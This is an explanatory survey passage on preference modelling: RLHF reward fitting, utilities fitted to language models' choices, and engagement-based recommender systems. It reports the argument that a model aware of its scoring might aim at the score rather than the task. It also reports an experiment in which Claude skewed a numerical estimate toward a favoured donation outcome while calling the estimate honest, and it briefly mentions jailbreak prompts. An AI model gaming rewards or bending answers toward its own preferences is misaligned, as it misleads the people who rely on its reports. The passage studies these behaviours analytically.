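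Fitting β also helped with some systematic mistakes. When simulated people were short-sighted and paid too much attention to the best moments, the policies learned with β = 1 had a normalised regret of 0.37, on a scale where 0 is optimal and 1 is as bad as acting at random. Fitting β lowered this to 0.11, and a program that knew the exact biases reached 0.05. But fitting β did not help with simulated people who were too optimistic about random events, whose behaviour did not resemble Boltzmann choice at any β.

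Ghosal and colleagues then tested seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The researchers made the demonstrations difficult by running the game at six steps a second and having the player's marker keep sliding if the player did not press a key in time. For each reward function, the program estimated β from the other four. Using this estimate significantly improved what the program learned from demonstrations (p = 0.02), but not what it learned from comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was clearest when the program could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001), because it could avoid the unreliable demonstrations.

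Seven people are too few to show how large the benefit would be elsewhere. But the simulations qualify the earlier finding that demonstrations are the best way to start. When people were very noisy, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations, even if people were equally noisy in both. A demonstrator who errs can choose any of a huge number of uninformative routes, while a comparison can offer two routes that differ in a useful way.

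### Giving less weight to biased answers

A single β for each kind of feedback treats every comparison of that kind as equally reliable. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, instead gave each comparison its own β. They asked a language model to estimate the probability D that the chosen answer reflected a cognitive bias, and set

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k·(θ − D))),

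where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and k controls how sharply it falls. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, for example, a D of 0.1 gives β = 0.98, and a D of 0.9 gives β = 0.02.

One of their examples is a problem devised by Tversky and Kahneman about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about discrimination. Most people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Suppose three people choose the wrong answer and one chooses the correct answer. With β = 1 for every choice, the fitted score of the wrong answer is higher by ln 3, or about 1.10. If β is 0.02 for the three wrong choices and 0.98 for the correct one, the score of the correct answer is higher by about 3.6. Because β depends on the chosen answer as well as the question, the method can still give weight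 to the choices of people who answer correctly.

The main experiment used about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. For each question, the researchers generated three labels favouring the biased answer for every one favouring the correct answer, then trained a small language model on the resulting reward. Here is how often it gave the correct answer:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4% |
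| Trained with a fixed β of 1 | 1.8% |
| Trained with a separate β for each comparison | 67.6% |

Other fixed values of β did no better than 1, as one would expect, since they mainly rescale the scores. The result for β = 1 also shows that training on a reward can magnify a majority. Only three-quarters of the labels favoured the biased answer, but the trained model was wrong 98% of the time because it learned to give the higher-scoring answer rather than each answer in proportion to its support.

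The method depends on whether the judge can recognise the bias. For the 21 biases that the judge identified with more than 85% accuracy, the correct-answer rate rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four where its accuracy was below 55%, the rate rose by at most one point. The judge also needed 20 labelled examples of each bias, because for some biases it had systematically picked the wrong answer as the biased one.

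The biased labels did not come from people, so the experiment does not show how well the method would handle the mixture of bias, taste and carelessness in real data. The experiment also relies on questions with a correct answer. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model decide which expressed preferences are genuine risks paternalism, but they defend doing so where decades of psychological experiments have documented an error. That defence is strong for the Linda problem, but weaker when someone prefers a cautious investment or a flattering reply. The language model supplies the normative assumption that, by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, behaviour alone cannot provide.

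### What a pooled reward measures

People disagree even when nobody makes mistakes, so a company that pools their comparisons has to combine conflicting preferences. For example, if three equal groups rank the answers ABC, BCA and CAB, they produce the cycle of two-thirds majorities described earlier. The fitted scores are then equal, which hides the disagreement.

In 2023, Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed that if people compare every pair of answers equally often, the Bradley–Terry scores rank the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that gives an answer a point for each rival it beats on each voter's list. Fitting the scores makes each answer's average predicted win rate against its rivals equal its average actual win rate. An answer with a higher score has a higher average predicted win rate, so it also wins more often on average.

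The fitted scores can contradict the majority. Suppose 60 people rank three answers A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. Answer A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, but everyone prefers B to C, so B's average win rate is 70%, compared with 60% for A and 20% for C. The fitted scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. They predict that 58% of people will choose B over A, but 60% choose A.

If the company had never included C, A would have ranked first. The ranking of A and B depends on which other answers the company tested, even though nobody's opinion of A or B has changed. The scores also don't reflect how much people care, so forty people for whom A would be a disaster count the same as forty who mildly dislike it.

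Training can then remove the minority's choice altogether. Companies usually penalise a chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour, because pushing it too hard towards a high learned score eventually makes its answers worse. As Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of training methods, explain, the best policy under the standard penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

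(original probability) × exp(r / τ),

where r is the learned reward and τ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose people compare only A and B, 60% prefer A, and the original chatbot wrote both equally often. The gap in reward is ln 1.5, or 0.41. With τ = 1, the trained chatbot writes A 60% of the time, matching the split among the raters. With τ = 0.1 it writes A 98% of the time, and without a penalty it always does. Researchers call the extreme case preference collapse.

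To serve the groups separately, the company would first have to find them, and the comparisons may not contain enough information to do that. Suppose half the raters rank the answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50, as it would if half ranked them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. The pooled comparisons are identical, even though everybody's second choice, and so the natural compromise, is B in the first population and A in the second. Raheja and Pochhi cite a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise comparisons cannot identify hidden groups of annotators, and that rankings of three or more answers are needed. In this example, it would also be enough to have each rater compare all three pairs and to record who made which choices.

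As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed estimating a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range is a sign that something missing from the data, such as who was judging or by what standard, affects the answer's score. In their experiments on chatbots, using these ranges made the models less vulnerable to prompts designed to get around their safety training.

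### Training without a single reward

Some newer methods appear to do without a reward but keep the same assumption. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), for instance, turns the formula for the best policy around, so that the reward becomes

r = τ·ln(new probability / original probability) + a constant.

The constant is the same for every answer to a question, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model. A program can then adjust the chatbot's probabilities from the comparisons without training a separate reward network. But each answer still has a hidden score, and no set of scores can reproduce a majority cycle.

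A general preference model takes two answers together and predicts which one people will prefer, instead of scoring each answer separately. It can therefore represent A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Each of these answers loses to another, so the predictions leave open which one the chatbot should give. Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed treating the problem as a game between two chatbots, where the one whose answer people prefer wins. Their method, Nash learning from human feedback, is meant to find a policy for choosing answers that wins at least half the time, on average, against any other policy.

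For the three groups in the cycle, that policy writes each answer a third of the time. Against a chatbot that always writes A, it ties when it writes A, wins a third of the time with B and two-thirds of the time with C, for an average of one half. A chatbot that always gave the same answer would lose two-thirds of the time to one that had learned to exploit it.

Dropping the single reward still leaves open how to treat a minority. If 60 people rank the answers A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A, the Nash policy always writes A, because a majority prefers A to each alternative. This respects the majority and does not depend on whether the company tested C, but it gives 40 people their last choice. The Bradley–Terry scores favour B, which is everyone's first or second choice. The two methods combine the same preferences according to different ideas of fairness, so the comparisons cannot determine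 which result is better.

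## Experiments that fit utilities to language models' choices

Researchers can also treat a trained language model as the chooser and fit utilities to its choices. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, did this for seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. But the models did no better work when promised high-utility outcomes than when promised low-utility ones. Such experiments can show how regular a model's choices are under particular prompts, but not that any outcome matters to the model.

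### Forced choices between outcomes

Zhou and Ackerman followed a procedure that Mazeika, Yin and colleagues introduced in *Utility Engineering* (2025). It starts from 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. Researchers show the model two of them, labelled A and B, and ask which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most experiments, Mazeika and colleagues asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the two options. Because 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, they concentrated on outcomes that they had rarely compared and whose utilities seemed close.

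They then fitted a version of Thurstone's model in which every outcome has its own mean μ and variance σ²:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard normal curve below z. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. If both variances are 2, it should choose x only 69% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open and 5 proprietary models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately for models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Cycles also became rarer, falling below 1% of sampled triples for the largest models, compared with the 25% that random choices would produce.

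Having few preference cycles is weak evidence that a model has values, since a program that always picked the longer description would have none. A test with gambles is harder to pass by accident. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a utility to each gamble, such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, and compared it with the average utility of the gamble's outcomes. The difference was smaller in more capable models. The fitting doesn't guarantee this agreement, because the utility scale comes from how inconsistent a model's choices are. The same trend appeared when models had to estimate the probabilities themselves, for example when comparing a Democratic victory in the 2028 US presidential election with victories by particular candidates.

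Slightly earlier, in 2023, Yiting Chen and colleagues tested whether a GPT model chooses rationally by giving it budget problems like those in the human experiments. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, summarise such studies as finding that models' choices are substantially consistent but also affected by context.

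In their replication, Zhou and Ackerman used newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, and fitted separate utilities for religions, animal species, countries and policies. The 28 fits were 89% to 100% accurate.

### Option order and neutral answers

Models sometimes choose the same letter whichever outcome it stands for. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. It consistently chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when the amount was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that "always pick A" is how the model expresses indifference when forced to choose. Averaging over both orders counts these answers as a 50–50 split, and utilities fitted to the averages predict held-out choices much better.

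This reply explains why order effects need not invalidate the fit, but it doesn't show that the model is indifferent in the sense utility theory requires. Someone who is exactly indifferent between $3,000 and a car should prefer $3,500 to the car. If a model choosing between $3,500 and the car still answers "A" in both orders, the two options may be hard for it to compare.

Mazeika and colleagues also translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the labels and placed the questions after long software logs. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the model's utilities stayed highly correlated across these versions. But every version still forced the model to choose.

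Offering a neutral option can greatly change the preferences a model expresses. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), GPT-4o compared the lives of people from 11 countries. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it answered "No preference" for every pair. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, it favoured some countries over others. This challenges the best-known result in *Utility Engineering*, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. But if the model had been entirely indifferent, its forced choices should also have balanced out across countries. A better interpretation is that it breaks ties consistently, which would matter if someone used it to allocate scarce medicine without letting it abstain.

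The ten-to-one figure also sounds more extreme than the choices behind it may be. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for each country,

U(N) = a·ln N + b,

where N is the number of lives. If a is the same for two countries, the exchange rate between them is exp((difference in b) / a). A rate of ten therefore requires a difference of 2.3a. If a were 0.1 and the two variances added up to 1, the model would choose the favoured country only 59% of the time when the numbers of lives were equal. A high exchange rate can come from a strong preference between countries or from paying little attention to the number of lives.

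The effect of neutral answers also depends on where researchers allow them. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), models' answers to abstract questions about values agreed much better with their forced choices in concrete scenarios when the models could answer the abstract questions neutrally. When they could give neutral answers in the scenarios, many models consistently chose "Depends" or "Equal Preference", and the correlation between the two sets of answers fell to around zero or below.

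### Stronger and weaker versions of an outcome

Random triples of outcomes are a weak test of whether a model's choices are consistent, because the outcomes often differ greatly in attractiveness, like a kayak and an asteroid impact. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, designed a harder test. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. They kept 100 of these sets after checks by people and another language model, then had models compare every version with 30 fixed alternatives.

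When models directly compared two versions from the same ladder, they chose the more attractive one 97% of the time on average. A model that prefers version 5 to version 4, and version 4 to some alternative, should also prefer version 5 to that alternative. The researchers therefore checked whether a model's rate of choosing the ladder's outcome rose or stayed the same at every step up the ladder. On average, it did so in only 59.5% of cases.

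| Model | Never falls, reasoning off | Never falls, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence does not rise with capability and that letting a model reason first usually helps. The contradictions are real, but the measure is a poor way to rank models. A model that always rejected the ladder's outcome would score 100%, because the rate at which it chose that outcome would never fall. Opus 4.6 had the highest score in the table partly because its choices changed little from one version to the next. The utilities fitted to the versions still predicted held-out choices well for most ladders, so a utility function can be a useful summary of a model's choices even when it gets the order of neighbouring versions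 wrong.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

In most of these tests, nothing happens after the model chooses. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares models' stated principles with their decisions in detailed scenarios and treats the decisions as revealed preferences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that these scenarios are still hypothetical. They instead had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose.

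Several models strongly favoured whichever option was in the first position, or whichever was in the second, so the researchers added a constant for position to the Bradley–Terry model. After this correction, models preferred explaining concepts to recommending products, and avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The fitted utilities typically implied a 97% chance of choosing the most popular type of question over the least popular. In another experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. They chose the shorter version more often for tedious work, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative work, such as writing metaphors.

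Like Mazeika and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found fewer cycles and stronger preferences in more capable models. This result does not directly contradict Ajayi and colleagues, because a model can rank different tasks consistently and still make mistakes when one outcome changes gradually.

Making the model do the task ties its choice to something it does. An hour of sorting words is a burden for a person, but we cannot assume that tedious work is bad for a language model, because that is part of what we want to find out.

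### Whether the utilities predict other behaviour

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. They asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Three language models judged pairs of entries without seeing the promise.

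| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| High-utility outcome, against low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to do well, against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator, against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

The other three comparisons show that the models could change the quality of their work and that the judges could notice the change. The result for harmful outcomes also shows that a promised consequence can affect the work, although Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid. Each model's own ranking did not affect its work.

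Preferences do affect some other behaviour. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes, with a user message saying that a donation would go to a good or a bad cause depending on whether the estimate exceeded a threshold. In one case, the good cause would get the donation if Claude Opus 4.6's estimate was below 40 million. In its summarised reasoning, Claude started at 54 million and kept lowering the number of spots per giraffe until the total was 36 million, while insisting that the estimate was honest.

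The giraffe experiment infers the model's values partly from the bias it is meant to explain. Another experiment avoids this by asking models separately which leisure activities they prefer. When a user then asked them to pick one of two activities at random, GPT, Gemini and some Claude models tended to pick the one they had said they preferred.

The difference from Zhou and Ackerman's result may depend on how directly the model controls the outcome. A lower estimate sends the money to the good cause immediately, whereas a better essay only improves the chance of winning a competition. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Betley and colleagues also found, in an exploratory experiment, that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

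Choices are also hard to interpret in games with other players, because a model that contributes to a shared pot may care about the others or may expect them to return the favour. Abels and colleagues therefore fitted preferences and decision-making together. Their utility function covers the model's own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. Other parameters allow for discounting, short-sighted planning, repetition and random lapses. They can separate the planner from the reward only by limiting what the planner can be, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem requires.

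The researchers compared three such games with 15 standard tests of preferences. Preferences fitted to the tests did not consistently predict what language models did in the games, but a model of choice fitted to one game helped predict choices in the others. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) likewise found that preferences inferred from choices under uncertainty described later actions much better than stated preferences did. A fitted utility therefore seems most useful for predicting behaviour in situations similar to those it was fitted to.

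### Training reward, fitted utility and represented goals

A fitted utility is different from the reward used in training and from a goal represented inside the model. Developers use the training reward to score a model's answers while they are adjusting it. A fitted utility is a number that an analyst assigns to an outcome afterwards, to summarise the model's choices. A represented goal is something inside the model that identifies an outcome and steers behaviour towards it. For example, a chatbot might receive a high training reward for saying that all lives are equally valuable, but rank nationalities when forced to choose, and have no goal concerning any nationality.

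Alex Turner argued for the first distinction in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. In his account, reward changes an agent by strengthening the computations that led to it, so a trained agent doesn't have to value reward or even represent it. The learner that Hayden and Niv describe works this way.

One objection is that some reinforcement learning systems do predict reward and search for actions that will produce more of it. Another is that training favours whatever scores well, so a model that understands how developers score it may do better by aiming at the score than at the intended task when the two differ. These objections show that an agent can come to pursue reward, but not that training with a reward is enough to make it do so.

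Developers can also change a fitted utility without using reward. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model to copy the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. They warn against confusing the reward models used in training with a language model's own values.

Wang and colleagues call many of the preferences they found emergent, because training objectives do not easily explain them. They note that developers often reward models for doing tedious tasks. But rewarding a model for sorting a list well when asked gives it little guidance on whether to choose a long list or a short one, so the aversion to tedium need not conflict with training.

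Mazeika and colleagues looked for represented goals by training linear probes, which predict an outcome's utility from a weighted sum of the model's internal activity. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as utilities fitted directly to the choices. This shows that the information is present inside the model, but not that the model uses it to choose. Hayden and Niv raised the same problem about neurons whose activity correlates with value. A stronger test would be to change the internal activity and check whether the model's choices and its work on other tasks change accordingly.

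Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended hypothetical questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a museum. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. This shows that the rankings extend beyond choices between two given options.

In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), Claude models sometimes passed up the more productive option in a letter-reading task, often after reading challenging content. Even if a model gives something up for an option it prefers, that would not show that the option matters to it. The study leaves open whether such models have any welfare.

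## Field evidence from recommender systems

Recommender systems choose the posts, videos or products that each person sees, and most of them treat a click or a minute of viewing as a sign of utility. They apply revealed preference to far more people than any laboratory could, and those people spend their own time on what they choose. Field data from these systems can show whether people's behaviour agrees with what they say they want, but not which of the two is their true preference.

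### How an engagement score is built

A social media platform ranks posts by predicting what each user will do with them. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) used predictions of ten types of engagement, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. A simple engagement score is a weighted sum of such predictions:

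score = w₁·P(like) + w₂·P(reply) + w₃·P(retweet) + …

Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 10. A tweet with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.2. A tweet with a 4% chance of a like and a 6% chance of a reply scores 0.64, so it goes higher in the feed.

The platform can check the probabilities against what people do next, but it can't check the weights this way, because nothing in the data shows how much a reply is worth to the person who writes it. If people reply to the second tweet because it infuriates them, predicting replies more accurately will only rank such tweets at the top more reliably. Platforms also run A/B tests, which give different versions of the feed to randomly chosen groups, and look for the version that brings people back most often. This assumes that people return to what is good for them, so it applies revealed preference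 again, this time to the whole feed.

The set of options is also less clear than in RLHF, where a rater compares two chatbot answers and rejects one. Someone who watches a video to the end has not rejected any particular alternative, and may not have chosen the video either if it started automatically.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

A platform whose only aim was to make people happy could still fail by maximising engagement. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show this with a model in which each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, but can close it only when an item doesn't tempt the impulsive self to keep scrolling.

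The model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item while the reflective self is still interested;
- W is the value of spending the same time on something else;
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self wants another;
- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self.

The reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that it gets nothing from the feed and loses W on every further item. The impulsive self keeps going for another p/(1 − p) items on average. Therefore

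session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W·p/(1 − p).

If the net value would be negative, the reflective self does not open the app. Here are five feeds, with W set to 1:

| Feed | v | q | p | Items viewed | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Stays interesting for longer | 2 | 0.933 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Hooks people | 2 | 0.9 | 0.833 | 15 | 5 |
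| Hooks people, but has better items | 2.8 | 0.9 | 0.833 | 15 | 13 |
| Pads out its material | 1.4 | 0.933 | 0 | 15 | 6 |

All four changes make sessions 50% longer, but two leave the user better off and two leave the user worse off. A platform that records only session length cannot tell which are which. The last feed harms the user without any impulsive scrolling, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

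If the platform keeps making the original feed harder to leave, sessions reach 20 items and have zero net value when p is about 0.91. Any further increase makes the user stop opening the app, so the platform would see engagement rise steadily and then suddenly drop to zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest other data that could distinguish these cases. A platform could survey people after each session and check whether their answers get better or worse when a change to the feed makes sessions longer. Comparing long and short sessions on the same feed is less reliable. On the feed that hooks people, the model implies an average net value of 5.9 for 20-item sessions and 2.3 for 10-item sessions, because longer sessions tend to contain more items the person wanted. The platform might conclude that long sessions are good for people, even though the original feed was worth 10. But if satisfaction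 falls as sessions get longer, the feed probably has a strong hook.

A platform could also ask people how long they had meant to stay. On both feeds that hook people, users stay for five items more than they wanted, and the platform can calculate p from that difference. But minimising regretted time would be a poor goal, because someone who never opens the app regrets none, and because these two feeds produce the same amount of regretted time even though one is worth 13 and the other 5.

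The model equates a person's actual preferences with those of their reflective self, an assumption that someone who enjoys an unplanned evening of silly videos might reject. There is experimental evidence, though, that many people want to restrain themselves. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports a randomised experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users, some of whom were given a tool for limiting their own future screen time. Nobody paid them to use it, but it reduced their use of social media and similar apps by 16% over 12 weeks. Using a model of habits and self-control, Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

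People's use of the limits does not depend on the model behind the 31% estimate. It is stronger evidence than a survey complaint because setting a limit is a choice with consequences. When someone sets a limit to prevent scrolling and later chooses to scroll, the two choices reveal conflicting preferences, and an analyst who accepts only revealed preferences still has to decide which to count.

### A click counts once

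People can also get too little from a recommender without having a self-control problem. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform that shows two items on each visit, and the user picks one or neither according to the Boltzmann rule. Popular items have a utility of 1 for everyone, and picking neither has a utility of 0. Niche items have a utility of −1 for most people and a very high utility for a few fans, with an average of 0.

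Engagement is the probability that the user picks something. When the platform shows two popular items, engagement is 2e/(1 + 2e), or 84%. Showing niche items to a fan raises it to nearly 100%, so the platform gains at most 16 percentage points, however much the fan loves them. For everyone else, replacing one popular item with a niche item lowers engagement to 76%. If fans are rare enough, the policy with the highest engagement never shows niche items, so the platform never finds out who the fans are.

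Besbes and colleagues compare this policy with one that starts by showing one item of each type and returns to two popular items if the user's choices suggest they are not a fan. If the platform discounts each later visit by a factor of 0.99, the second policy produces 0.12% less engagement and 53.4% more utility. If the platform counts only the current visit, engagement falls by 10.6% and utility rises by 29.3%.

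These percentages come from a stylised model, not a real platform, and they depend on fans liking niche items enormously. For instance, if one user in a thousand is a fan, an average utility of 0 requires a utility of 999 for that fan. Large gains in utility for small losses of engagement also appeared in simulations with other distributions of tastes. In every case, this happens because a click counts once, whether the person mildly likes the item or loves it.

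### What Twitter users said they wanted

In an audit published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025, Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter users value what the platform's engagement algorithm shows them. They recruited 806 American users in February 2023 and collected, through their browsers, the first ten tweets from each person's engagement-based feed. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that each person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

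| Engagement feed compared with the most recent tweets | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Wants to see tweets like it, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wants to see tweets like it, political tweets | −0.18 |
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 |
| Political tweet expresses hostility to the other side | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other political side after reading the tweet | −0.17 |

Participants rated the algorithm's selection only slightly higher overall, and its political tweets lower. Twitter's randomised experiments had shown that the engagement-based feed makes people spend more time on the platform. These results suggest a gap between behaviour and stated preference, but they come from different people, and the audit did not measure how long its 806 participants spent on each feed.

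The gap has at least two explanations. People may read angry tweets on impulse and regret it, or they may enjoy them and be reluctant to say so. Both predict more time on the feed and lower ratings, so the audit's data cannot distinguish between them. Participants also had to judge about twenty tweets one by one, whereas in ordinary use they could scroll past the ones they disliked. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole.

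Milli and colleagues also simulated a Twitter feed based on people's answers, made up of the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based one, but it was less partisan mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It also contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People's considered answers can therefore favour one-sided content too. The simulation had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so it is weak evidence of what a platform could find among millions.

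### Adding survey answers to the ranking

Several companies now use survey answers together with engagement. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking randomly chosen viewers how well a video matched their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta's earlier rules for inferring interests had a precision of 48.3%, meaning that viewers agreed with less than half of the matches the rules identified. A model trained on the survey answers raised the precision to 63.2%.

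Meta then added the predicted answer to the formula that ranks videos. In an A/B test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, describe a similar test at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company. Viewers could say whether they were satisfied with a video, dissatisfied or uncertain. The researchers used a version of DPO that treats a video with a better answer as preferred to one with a worse answer, although the viewer never compared the two. Over seven days, "satisfied" answers rose by 0.93% in one part of the platform and 0.53% in another. In the same two parts, "dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.65% and 1.13%, and watch time rose by 0.56% and 0.46%.

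In both tests, engagement and satisfaction increased together, so a platform does not always have to sacrifice one for the other, though the two may still conflict in other cases. The figures are the companies' own, and a company has little commercial reason to launch a feed that satisfies people more but makes them watch less. Li and colleagues interpret the increase in watch time as a sign of lasting value, but a seven-day test cannot show that. They also validate their questionnaire by showing that satisfied viewers engage more with a video. This suggests that people understand the question, but if behaviour is an unreliable measure of satisfaction, agreement with behaviour is weak evidence that the answers are accurate.

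Researchers outside the companies have tested larger changes. A two-month experiment compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and a feed that gave less weight to extreme users and toxic posts (Northwestern University, 2026). The team analysed roughly 20 million posts and surveyed participants every week. The third feed reduced people's exposure to toxic content, and they enjoyed the platform about as much.

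Another trial, summarised in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, tested new rankings on three platforms. The new rankings reduced an index of hostility between political sides by 0.03 standard deviations. Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Participants also reported more negative experiences on social media, while their well-being did not change detectably. Because these results are mixed, judging whether the new feeds were better or worse for users requires choosing among the measures.

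### The case for behavioural data

Behavioural data are much more plentiful than survey answers. Kuaishou shows its questionnaire on about 0.5% of video views, and fewer than 2% of viewers click on it, which gives at most one answer per 10,000 views. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building A News Recommender* (2025) reports the same problem on an academic news platform, where very few readers filled in even short weekly surveys. People who answer may also differ from those who don't, so Meta reweights the answers. Reweighting can correct only for differences the company has recorded, such as how active people are.

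People may also describe themselves in a flattering way. When Netflix replaced its five-star ratings with a thumbs up or down in 2017, its executive Todd Yellin said that users gave documentaries five stars and silly films three, but watched the silly films more. Past viewing is the better guide to what someone will watch tonight. The ratings could still be sincere, since a person can think a documentary is excellent but be too tired to watch it. This gap between ratings and viewing resembles the preference reversals found in laboratories, where people choose one gamble but put a higher price on the other.

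Stated preferences failed more clearly in Paul Eastwick and Eli Finkel's 2008 speed-dating study. Students said beforehand how much they cared about qualities such as looks and earning prospects, but their answers did not predict which kinds of people they were attracted to at the event. However, these were general statements about imagined partners, which require much more self-knowledge than answering a question about a video one has just watched.

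In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) surveyed users of a large social media platform in 18 countries. They asked whether a video matched the viewer's interests, whether it was worth their time, and how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. Each question received between 58,000 and 77,000 answers. Answers about returning were better predictors of whether people came back the next day than answers to the other two questions or engagement signals such as clicks and likes. The advantage was especially large for people with little history on the platform.

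This weakens the claim that surveys are bad at prediction, but it does not show that the answers measure what is good for people. Someone who struggles to stay off an app may correctly predict they will return tomorrow while wishing they wouldn't. The questions also measured different things. Answers about returning correlated at 0.63 with answers about time well spent and at 0.58 with answers about interests. A platform that replaces engagement with stated preference therefore still has to decide which question to ask.

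Behavioural data can be useful to the people who produce them. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, cite a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, which found that personalised rankings gave shoppers substantially more consumer surplus than a bestseller list, although some gained much more than others. Consumer surplus is the difference between what a product is worth to buyers and what they pay. Economists usually estimate it from choices, so this evidence is convincing only if the choices were good ones, which is more plausible when people are comparing products than when they are scrolling late at night.

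In Uğurel and Yabe's example, a diner sits through traffic to reach a highly rated restaurant across town and leaves wishing they had gone to a nearby café. The visit shows that the diner expected the trip to be worthwhile, but a system that counts it as a success will recommend the restaurant again.

### Recommendations that change tastes

Recommendations may change people's tastes, which we have so far assumed stay the same while the platform measures them. Suppose someone clicks on 50% of the documentaries and 40% of the celebrity videos they see. After 20 celebrity videos they develop a taste for them, and the rates change to 30% and 70%. Over 100 recommendations, showing only documentaries produces 50 clicks, while showing only celebrity videos produces 64 (8 from the first 20 videos and 56 from the other 80). A system that maximises clicks over the whole period will therefore change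 the person's tastes, even if nobody designed it to.

Afterwards, both clicks and survey answers will show that the person prefers celebrity videos. The change was for the worse by their original tastes but for the better by their new ones. Whether it was good for them depends partly on whether satisfying preferences makes a life go well.

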